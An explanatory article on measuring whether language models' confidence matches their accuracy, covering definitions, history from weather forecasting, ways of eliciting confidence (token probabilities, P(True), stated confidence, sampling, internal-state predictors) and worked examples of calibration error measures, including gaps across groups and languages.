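# Measuring whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy, overall and across groups of people and languages

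## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are built on them. Some of a model's answers to factual questions are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as smoothly as the right ones. A number showing how likely each answer is to be right would therefore be useful, if it were accurate. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

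### From next-token probabilities to confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

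In the first stage of training, developers fit these probabilities to a very large body of text. The resulting model continues a passage well, but the lecturers of CS 61A, an introductory computer science course, tell their students that it is not a good chatbot. Developers then train it to follow requests and converse, using requests paired with good responses and usually also people's ratings of its replies. Instruction tuning here means this later training.

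A model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that a particular answer is correct, whereas a token probability is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text. The two can coincide when the whole answer is a single option letter, as in a multiple-choice test. Otherwise, an evaluator has to get the confidence another way, such as by asking the model for it or sampling many answers to the same question.

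### The definition

A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 mornings is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of those days. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster was overconfident about rain, and if it rains on 85, underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single dry day doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated. A 70% forecast allows for three dry days in ten.

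For a language model, "it rained" becomes "the answer was correct". Someone marks each answer against a reference, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and compares the marks with the confidences. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to this:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

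A model's confidence is calibrated if, at every confidence level p, the share of its answers that are correct equals p. No real system meets this condition exactly, and no finite set of graded answers could prove that one did, so evaluators group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level p, so a model can be miscalibrated even when its mean confidence equals its overall accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.5, and 70% of each half are right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is zero. But the model is overconfident in the answers it gives at 0.9 and underconfident in those it gives at 0.5.

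### What calibration leaves out

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model can be calibrated and still make many mistakes. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated, even though it is wrong 40 times. Another model gets 90 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. Most people would rather have the second model's answers, but only the first model's confidence matches how often it is right.

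Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The model that always gives 0.6 has no discrimination, because its confidence can't be used to pick out the 40 incorrect answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. For this model it is 0.5, the same as guessing. Suppose another model gives 0.95 to each of its 60 correct answers and 0.90 to each of its 40 incorrect ones. Its ranking is perfect and its AUROC is 1, but every answer it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes AUROC as "indifferent to calibration".

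Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, trained a simple classifier on simulated data. It reached 99% accuracy and a ranking score of 1.00, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 14 percentage points on average.

Researchers differ on which property should come first. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) counts ranking among the two key properties of a useful confidence score. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, go further and argue that a score must rank answers informatively before overconfidence is worth discussing. This view has some merit, because a later correction can often fix scores that rank answers well but are too high or too low. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, however, changing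 that number cannot separate good answers from bad. Putting ranking first suits a system that answers the questions it is most confident about and declines the rest, but it works less well for a reader who sees a single answer and its confidence score, with nothing to rank it against.

### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence, though many papers treat them as opposites. Uncertainty depends only on the question and describes how widely the model's probability spreads over possible answers, while confidence also depends on a particular answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of asking for the capital of France. Measuring uncertainty requires the whole distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and so on, but the probability of "Paris" alone can serve as the confidence in that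 answer.

A model can have the same confidence in its chosen answer on two questions but spread its probabilities differently. Suppose it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.5 on both. On the first question it puts the other 0.5 on a single rival, and on the second it puts 0.01 on each of fifty rivals. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 1 bit for the first question and about 3.8 bits for the second.

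A wide spread of answers does not always mean that the model lacks knowledge. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. A narrow spread does not mean that the answer is right, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that their method, which measures spread, is not suited to such consistent errors.

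This distinction matters for calibration because the definition above applies to confidence. An entropy of 3.8 bits is not a probability of being correct, so we can't compare it directly with the share of correct answers.

### From rain forecasts to free text

Meteorologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) pointed out that under many scoring schemes, a forecaster could score better by hedging than by forecasting what he actually expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring probabilities by their squared distance from what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster has no reason to report probabilities other than the ones he believes. In one example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect. Forecasting a 30% chance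 of rain every time would have scored 0.42, even though it rained on exactly 30% of the occasions.

Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for a series of 85 forecasts. The two were related, but not closely enough, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. This is the idea behind recalibration, a correction fitted on past results. As Brier warned, good agreement between forecast and frequency does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones are near 0 or 1.

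By 1965 the US weather service routinely forecast the probability of rain, so researchers could study many people who stated probabilities as part of their job. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, asked two experienced forecasters in Denver for temperature ranges that they thought 50% and 75% likely to contain the coming high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the 75% ranges contained the temperature 73% of the time and the 50% ranges 45% of the time. Two people are a small sample, but Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on wider American programmes and again concluded that forecasters can give "reliable" probabilities, the meteorologists' term for calibrated ones.

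The reliability diagram, which comes from this field, plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021, *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*). Calibrated forecasts lie close to the diagonal. For a model's answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram is easier to draw than to read, and Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, trace complaints about its ambiguity to Murphy and Winkler's 1977 paper.

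Machine learning researchers first studied calibration in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Naeini and colleagues observed that researchers had studied discrimination far more than calibration, and they used a summary number, the expected calibration error, that later work on neural networks adopted. Two years later, Guo and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks, a 5-layer LeNet designed in 1998 and a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

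Guo and colleagues offer an explanation, though they do not claim to have proved it. Training raises the probability that a network assigns to the right label. Once the network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can improve its training score only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. Whatever the cause, their comparison showed that calibration does not automatically improve with accuracy.

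Unlike a classifier, a model that writes free text has no fixed list of outputs, and it can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model may put nearly all its probability on the right city but spread it across many wordings, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their models lettered options, so that the probability of "(B)" covered both "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

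When a question has no lettered options, someone has to decide which wordings count as the same answer, and the decision is sometimes debatable. One of Farquhar and colleagues' questions asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Their procedure treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it measured uncertainty where there was probably almost none.

Longer replies are also harder to mark, because a biography with ten true claims and two false ones is neither correct nor incorrect as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and marked each one. Instruction tuning is another complication because it can skew the token probabilities.

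### Four kinds of miscalibration

Some researchers want to broaden the concept of calibration now that models do much more than classify. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that several failures usually studied separately are all kinds of miscalibration. "Probabilistic" miscalibration is a failure to match a distribution that the user specified. For example, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may give 7 more than 60% of the time. "Semantic" miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness, as when a model confidently miscounts the letters in "strawberry". "Distributional" miscalibration is the narrowing of many valid outputs to a few clichés, for example in stories about Black characters. "Metacognitive" miscalibration is a model's misjudgement of its own competence, as when it spends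 a thousand tokens on 2 + 3.

Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that these four failures are separate problems with separate causes and remedies. Looking facts up in a database, for instance, reduces false claims but doesn't make stories more varied. They reply that such remedies are patches, and that all four failures come from a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. Their argument doesn't need the claim of a common cause. Elsewhere they call the framework diagnostic rather than causal, and it works well enough as a diagnostic, since for each failure one can compare what the model produced with what it should have matched. They support the stronger, causal claim with a range of examples, but not with an experiment in which fixing one failure reduced the others.

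The sections that follow concern semantic miscalibration, the gap between confidence in an answer and its correctness.

### When the average hides a group

The definition of calibration pools all answers together, so a model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for particular groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 medical answers, each with confidence 0.8, and 800 are correct. It is calibrated overall. But suppose 800 of the questions were in English and 200 in Swahili, and the model got 660 of the English ones right (82.5%) and 140 of the Swahili ones (70%). It is then underconfident by 2.5 percentage points in English and overconfident by 10 points in Swahili, and these errors cancel when the answers are pooled.

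*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, computed calibration separately on each held-out portion of the data, because pooling portions with different cancer rates lets overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

Suppose a clinic uses the model and sends any answer with confidence of 0.8 or more straight to the patient, while a nurse checks the rest. By setting that threshold, the clinic accepted about 20 wrong answers in 100. Swahili speakers get 30, and neither they nor the clinic can see this from the overall figure. Miscalibration can also harm people who don't use the model themselves. If the groups were male and female patients and a doctor asked the questions, the patient would bear the consequences of the doctor being misled. If the model were underconfident, patients would have to wait for a nurse to check answers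 that were good enough to send.

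## Getting a confidence figure from a model

A calibration study needs a confidence figure for every answer and a mark of 1 or 0 for whether the answer was correct. A chatbot's reply normally comes with neither, so the evaluator has to decide what event the confidence refers to, who or what will mark the answers, and how to get the confidence from the model. Each of these choices can change the result.

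### Which event the confidence refers to

The definition of calibration concerns confidence in one particular answer. An evaluator might instead want to know how likely the model is to get a question right on any given attempt. These probabilities can differ because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose 20 of 30 attempts at a question are right. The model's chance of answering that question correctly is then about 0.67, but a good confidence for one of the ten wrong answers would be much lower. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call calibration for single answers "response calibration" and calibration for questions "capability calibration". They argue that capability calibration is better for deciding how many attempts are worth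 making.

Kadavath and colleagues call the question-level probability P(IK), for "I know", and estimate its true value as the share of 30 sampled answers that are correct. The name can mislead, because a model can often be right without knowing the answer. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random.

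A probability of success also depends on how much effort the model is assumed to spend. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its stated probabilities of resolving them averaged 0.617, but the observed rate was 0.103. They warn that the campaign was exploratory and had no fixed budget per problem, so more attempts might have raised the rate, although a sixfold difference is hard to attribute to effort alone.

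### Who marks the answers

Marking multiple-choice answers requires only an answer key. Free-text answers are harder to mark, because exact matching against a reference rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and human markers are slow and expensive. Many studies therefore use a second language model as the marker.

Mistakes in marking the answers affect the calibration figure, whoever does the marking. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.8, and the marker wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. Measured accuracy falls to 72%, so the model appears overconfident by 8 percentage points even though its mean confidence matches its true accuracy. A marker that rejects a larger share of correct answers in Swahili than in English would likewise create an apparent calibration gap between the two languages.

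Marking errors can also change which confidence method looks best, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Errors unrelated to the confidences pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which makes the methods harder to tell apart but doesn't favour any of them. Errors can favour some methods when both the errors and the confidences depend on something else, such as answer length. For example, one popular automatic marker scores the word overlap between answer and reference, which penalises long answers, and some confidence methods also give long answers lower scores. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as real confidence methods with markers of this sort, but came last when a language model did the marking.

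To find out which markers to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the model-based markers agreed most closely with those people. They advise checking any such marker against people before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model to mark answers and to supply confidence in them, because its mistakes in the two roles are likely to coincide.

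### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator labels the options with letters, ends the prompt where the answer letter should come, and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. The letter with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. This takes one pass through the model but requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

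The probabilities of the answer letters only show how the options compare with one another, so they can favour the least bad option even when every option is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely.

Instruction tuning can also make the letter probabilities match accuracy less closely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the original and tuned versions of six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over bins of answers. The ECE of the letter probabilities averaged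 about 0.06 before tuning and 0.22 after it, when the tuned models were used in their usual chat format.

When the answer is a phrase or sentence, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even if the answer is correct. A common remedy is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, observe that it has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide a low probability on the word that determines whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as six tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 for the first five and 0.4 for "Sydney". The product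 is 0.38, but the geometric mean is 0.85.

Neither calculation accounts for one answer having many wordings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The two wordings of the Paris answer have a combined probability of 0.9, but neither has more than 0.5 on its own.

"Token probability" can therefore mean different quantities, and studies that use the same name for them can disagree. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) also compared original and tuned versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and concluded that tuning improved calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whose sample also included Qwen3 models, found that calibration got worse after tuning. But Tao and colleagues took the geometric mean over the whole response, including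 some reasoning, and used a harder test, so neither result shows that the other is wrong.

### P(True): asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues got around the problem of wording with a method called P(True), which turns any answer into a multiple-choice question. The model first answers the question freely. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is the confidence figure, so the evaluator only has to read the probability of one letter, however long or unusually worded the answer is.

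Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 0.5. Calibration improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples with the right verdicts, so the method needs some answers already marked right or wrong, even though it involves no training. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least on tasks with short answers. The gain was smaller for code and mathematical word problems.

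Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily than their own. They suggest this is because a model's wrong answers are ones it already finds plausible.

### Verbalised confidence

An evaluator can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. This verbalised confidence doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study, trained GPT-3 to give such estimates and distinguished them from the two kinds of token-based confidence described above.

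The model can express its confidence in words instead of numbers, but then someone has to assign a probability to each phrase. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with a probability range for each, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

*Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made verbalised confidence popular. Earlier evidence suggested that training on people's ratings damaged token probabilities, and Tian and colleagues tested whether five chat models of the time could state better probabilities in their answers. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. In the best-known version of their prompt, the model gives several guesses with a probability for each, and the evaluator keeps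 the guess with the highest probability.

GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.056 on the science questions when it gave four guesses, and from 0.445 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Claude 1 and Llama 2 gained less, and when Claude 1 gave only one guess on the science questions, its ECE rose. For the starting figures in these comparisons, Tian and colleagues estimated token probabilities from how often ten sampled answers agreed, because most of the companies did not release the true ones. Their results therefore show that a stated number could be better calibrated than agreement among samples.

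Their results also suggest that asking for more guesses helps mainly by lowering confidences that were too high. ChatGPT's ECE on the science questions was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four, but a measure of how well its confidences ranked its answers rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. The choice of scale for converting words to numbers had a similar effect. On TruthfulQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.306 when phrases such as "highly likely" were given values from a survey of 123 people, and 0.125 when the values came from the model's measured accuracy on other questions.

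Later work supports the advice to consider alternatives. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared 24 methods on four newer models, including GPT-5-mini. When a model stated its confidence in a single answer after reasoning, the average ECE on free-text questions was 0.23. When it had to divide a total confidence of 1 among several candidate answers and "none of the above", the average was 0.14.

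The claim that stated confidences beat agreement among samples has held up less well. In the same evaluation, confidences from a single reply had average AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the prompt. Averaging the stated confidences over five sampled replies raised these to between 0.79 and 0.83 and lowered the average ECE for every prompt. But on a set of conversational questions that GPT-5-mini nearly always answered correctly, averaging raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.11, probably because a few stray samples lowered confidences that had been about right.

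Small models often give almost the same number every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt just asks for a percentage. Larger models can have the same problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected stated confidences from 15 leading models and computed the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The baseline was 0.1875, which is the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Several models scored worse than this despite reasonable accuracy, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

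Researchers disagree about whether a model's confidence is better measured from its words or from the numbers it states. Tian and colleagues judged numbers at least as good as words, and words also did worse in the 2026 comparison of 24 methods. Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with 80 models, but they used a second language model to score how doubtful each response sounded, rather than having the models choose from a list of phrases. On average, these scores beat both stated numbers and token probabilities. Some of the advantage may be spurious, because small models often ignored the instructions, and the scoring model tended to give high uncertainty scores to the resulting replies, which were also wrong. Tao and colleagues checked the scoring model only in a small experiment.

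### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

P(True) and verbalised confidence both involve showing the model an answer, and whose answer it appears to be affects the result. Chat models receive text in a template whose markers show which turns came from the user and which from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these markers to test whether the six tuned models in their study were more confident in answers that appeared to be the models' own.

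One study presented each of the four options for every MMLU question twice, once in the model's turn, as if the model had already given that answer, and once in the user's message. It measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with the seven-step scale. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" comes from the seven-step scale. The difference varied widely between models. It was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model with percentages and 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model with the seven-step scale.

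The scale may account for part of the largest average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced its words evenly from 0 to 1, so each word adds about 17 percentage points to the one below it, and "very high" counts as certainty.

The effect also appeared beyond multiple-choice questions, on mathematical word problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. It appeared beyond small open models too, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods with GPT-5.2 on MMLU.

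"Own" here means only that the answer appeared in the model's turn. In the main experiment, the models had not chosen the answers, and three in four were wrong. The prompts for the percentage and the seven-step scale also differed in wording between conditions, asking about "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, so these prompts do not fully separate the effect of position from the effect of the word "your". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* falls between the two conditions, because it quotes the answer in a new prompt but labels it as the model's previous answer.

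Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This reduced the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True) and from 0.50 to 0.24 for the seven-step scale. The change is easy to make and needs no training, but it may work mostly by lowering the confidence figures. They scored all four options for each question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were correct, and calibrated confidences would add up to 100% per question on average. When the answers appeared in the model's turn, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average. Lowering such figures by almost any means would improve calibration. The same change could worsen calibration in an underconfident model.

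The finding matters for comparing studies because two evaluators could ask the same model for a percentage on the same questions, but put the answer in different turns and report confidences many points apart.

### Sampling the same question many times

In self-consistency, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence figure. This requires neither token probabilities nor asking the model how confident it is, but it multiplies the computation. Ten samples give a coarse figure, since the share can only be a multiple of 0.1. If a model's true rate of giving an answer is 0.7, the share in ten samples is typically off by about 0.14. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with ChatGPT and saw no meaningful improvement in calibration, so they kept to ten.

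Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to a question with four options, and the options receive 7, 2, 1 and 0 of them. Self-consistency is 7/10, or 0.70. Another way to summarise the same samples is by their entropy:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.802 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum entropy for four options is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, so this entropy is 0.578 of the maximum. Some evaluators subtract this fraction from one to get a "confidence", which here is 0.42.

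The same ten samples have now produced confidences of 0.70 and 0.42. If 70% of answers with this pattern are correct, the evaluator who uses self-consistency finds perfect agreement, and the one who uses entropy reports that the model is underconfident by 28 percentage points. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, but the second is not a probability of being correct. It changes with things that have no bearing on how often the model gives its favourite answer:

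| Samples for each option | Self-consistency | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 7, 2, 1, and seven options with none | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In the last row, adding six options that the model never chose raises the "confidence" from 0.42 to 0.65, because the maximum possible entropy is larger.

Self-consistency is at least a probability, since it estimates how likely the model is to give a particular answer. It may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model that repeats the same misconception in all ten sampled answers has a self-consistency of 1.

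With free text, the evaluator must first decide which samples agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed further, groups them by meaning. The model produces several answers, and a second model compares them in pairs, grouping two together if each implies the other, given the question. The evaluator then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over groups instead of wordings. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings but 0.33 nats over the two meanings. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the grouping decisions by hand and found 92.7% right on trivia questions and 95.5% on conversational ones.

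When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues count the samples in each group instead, which worked about as well. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary entropy over wordings averaged 0.691 and P(True) 0.698, though P(True) seemed to improve with larger models. In the 2026 comparison of 24 methods, which used newer models and five samples, semantic entropy averaged 0.76, slightly behind several later methods that also compare the meanings of samples.

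An evaluator has to convert each semantic entropy to a number between 0 and 1 before computing a calibration error. The 2026 comparison set aside 50 questions per dataset for tuning such conversions and other settings, and treated the resulting calibration errors as secondary evidence. A high calibration error may be due as much to the conversion as to the method. An evaluator can instead skip the entropy and use the share of samples in the same group as the answer as the confidence. This extends self-consistency to free text.

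### Predictors trained on internal states

All the methods described so far use what a model writes or the probabilities of its next tokens. Some researchers instead use the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers its network computes as it processes a question. They train a small predictor to turn these numbers into a probability that the model will answer correctly. This requires access to the network and a set of answers marked right or wrong, but the trained predictor takes little compute and can give a figure before the model has written anything.

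Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their model to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained this output, along with the rest of the network, to predict the share that were correct. Their largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other kinds of task they were often poor, and mostly too low. On a story-completion test, the predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.853 for one whose training included that test.

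Farquhar and colleagues saw the same weakness in a simpler version that left the language model unchanged and fitted a standard statistical formula, logistic regression, to its final internal state. This predictor performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. An evaluator who trains a predictor on English questions therefore can't assume it will work on Swahili ones. If the two languages then show different calibration errors, the difference may come from the predictor rather than the model.

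## Computing calibration error from marked answers

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark, an evaluator can summarise how well the two agree. There are many measures for this, and they can rank the same two models differently. The table below gives 100 invented marked answers, few enough to work through each measure by hand.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
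|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| All (mean 0.79) | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.09 |

### Drawing the reliability diagram

The reliability diagram for these answers has three points. The points at confidence 0.95 and 0.75 lie below the diagonal by 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, which indicates overconfidence. The point at 0.55 lies 0.05 above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence. From the lowest point to the highest, confidence increases by 0.40 but accuracy increases by only 0.20.

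Most methods produce many different confidences, so the evaluator sorts the answers into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the resulting diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. In the example, the point for 20 answers looks like the points for 40.

Adding a histogram solves this problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, puts two histograms under each diagram, one showing confidence for correct answers and the other for incorrect answers. It also marks mean confidence and accuracy with a cross. In the example, the cross would be at a confidence of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.70, and the histograms would overlap heavily because 22 of the 30 incorrect answers have a confidence of 0.75 or more.

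### Averaging the gaps

The signed gap is the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

signed gap = (40 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.55)/100 − 70/100 = 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09.

The model is overconfident by 9 percentage points on the whole. In this figure, the underconfidence at 0.55 cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents such cancelling between bins by ignoring the sign of each bin's gap. It weights each bin by its share of the answers:

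Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. If three bins hold 40%, 40% and 20% of the answers and have gaps of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that this kind of error splits exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence. Here the two overconfident bins contribute 0.10 and the underconfident bin contributes 0.01. Their sum is the ECE, 0.11, and their difference is the signed gap, 0.09. Reporting both parts would give a reader more information than reporting the ECE or the signed gap alone.

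Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more:

0.4 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0135, and √0.0135 = 0.116.

The root-mean-square calibration error can't be smaller than the ECE for the same bins, and it equals the ECE only when every gap is the same size. Some papers leave out the square root. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) uses the name "ℓ2-ECE" for the squared quantity, which is 0.0135 here. That figure and the ECE of 0.11 describe the same answers, but a reader who saw them in different papers might conclude that one model was about eight times better calibrated than the other.

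An average can hide a serious error at one confidence level. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it is 0.15, the gap for answers with confidence 0.95. But a bin with very few answers can determine the result. If the model gave one more answer, with confidence 0.30, and it was correct, the maximum calibration error would rise from 0.15 to 0.70, while the ECE would rise only from 0.11 to about 0.116.

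### What happens inside and between bins

The main example has only three confidence values, each in its own bin, so binning hides no error. When a bin contains different confidences, errors inside it can cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin covering 0.6 to 0.8 have a confidence of 0.62 and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and are right 62% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.16. Wider bins allow more cancelling. If all 100 answers in the main example went into one bin, the ECE would be 0.09, the absolute value of the signed gap.

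Computing ECE at each exact confidence value, without bins, has a different problem, which is that tiny changes in confidence can change the result greatly. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.5 and half are right, so its ECE is zero. If the confidence of the 50 correct answers rises to 0.501 and that of the 50 incorrect ones falls to 0.499, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. No confidence has moved by more than 0.001, but the ECE is now almost as high as that of a model that is always certain and right half the time. Bins with an edge at 0.5 give the same result. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out where such jumps occur.

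Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, give a less extreme example. They start with nearly calibrated predictions and move the correct ones up and the incorrect ones down, each by at most 0.05. This raises the 20-bin ECE from 0.06 to 0.31. They argue that a good measure should reflect how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated, which here is not far.

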